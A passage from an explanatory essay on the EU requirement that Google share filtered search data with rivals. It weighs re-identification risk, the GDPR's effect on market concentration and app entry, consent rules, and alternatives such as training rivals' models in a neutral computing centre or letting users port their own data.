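risk = probability that someone attacks × probability that the attack succeeds

The contracts, audits and separate computing environments that the Commission requires reduce the first factor, because a recipient that risks losing its licence has good reason not to try to identify people. The filters reduce the second. However, the result assumes that Google's software catches at least 88 percent of names and other direct identifiers, which the researchers didn't test. The rate was above the threshold in one region and might be different for people who don't attend conferences.

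In *Anonymous in Name Only*, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) conclude the opposite. They examined six months of filtered searches from Ireland and Spain and report examples of identifying people, linking their records and inferring confidential facts about them with simple methods that an attacker could automate. In their view, the measures fail all three of the EU data protection board's tests for anonymity, which require that nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to others or infer something specific from it.

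The two teams disagree more about which standard to apply than about the facts. Sánchez and colleagues want a mathematical guarantee that holds no matter who has the data. d'Entremont and colleagues accept a small chance of failure if other safeguards make an attack unlikely. Examples can disprove a guarantee, but they don't show how common the problem is. The Irish sample also has only 4.87 million records, fewer than one per resident over six months, so it must leave out most of what people searched for.

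Both teams point out, and the Commission acknowledges, that the filters protect the person who types a query but not the person it is about. A search for "Mary Murphy bankruptcy" could pass the filters because many people have searched for each part of it. Recipients must still follow the GDPR for such records, but more companies will have them.

Google's preferred filter had far fewer of these problems because it deleted nearly everything rare, but it was also nearly useless to rivals. When protecting privacy means withholding data, the strictest rule often suits the data holder best. In another example, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over the way it made other companies' apps ask permission to track iPhone users. The authority objected to how Apple had protected privacy, not to the goal of protecting it.

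General privacy laws can also increase market concentration. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites when the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising.

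Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have made money from data that users would rather have kept private, so their exit was not necessarily a loss. But a fixed compliance cost is hardest on small companies. A legal bill of €1 million comes to 1 cent per user for a company with 100 million users and €10 per user for one with 100,000.

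Some privacy rules avoid this drawback. The DMA also bans gatekeepers from combining personal data across their services unless users consent, which both protects privacy and weakens the leader. In the earlier example of a company with a search engine and an assistant, breaking the connection between them would shrink its lead in search and remove its lead in assistants. Consent is the weak point, because a company can make refusing unpleasant. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in 2025 for making users choose between consenting and paying.

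Another design would send the rival's software to the data. A rival search engine could train its ranking system on Google's records in a neutral body's computing centre and take away only the trained parameters, with noise added. The rival would never see the search about the ferry and the dogs, but it might still learn from millions of such searches that people who mention a wheelchair tend to click on pages with access details. Google's rivals might get much of the benefit for rare queries this way. Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of Google Search, and the neutral body would need enough computing power to train several companies' systems.

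Users could also move their own data. A person who wants a new assistant to know her habits can agree to transfer her search history, without relying on a filter to predict what she would mind sharing. This makes it easier to switch to a rival, although few people may bother, and the rival still wouldn't get other users' records. It also doesn't settle who may decide about shared data, since her email archive contains messages from hundreds of other people who didn't agree to the move.
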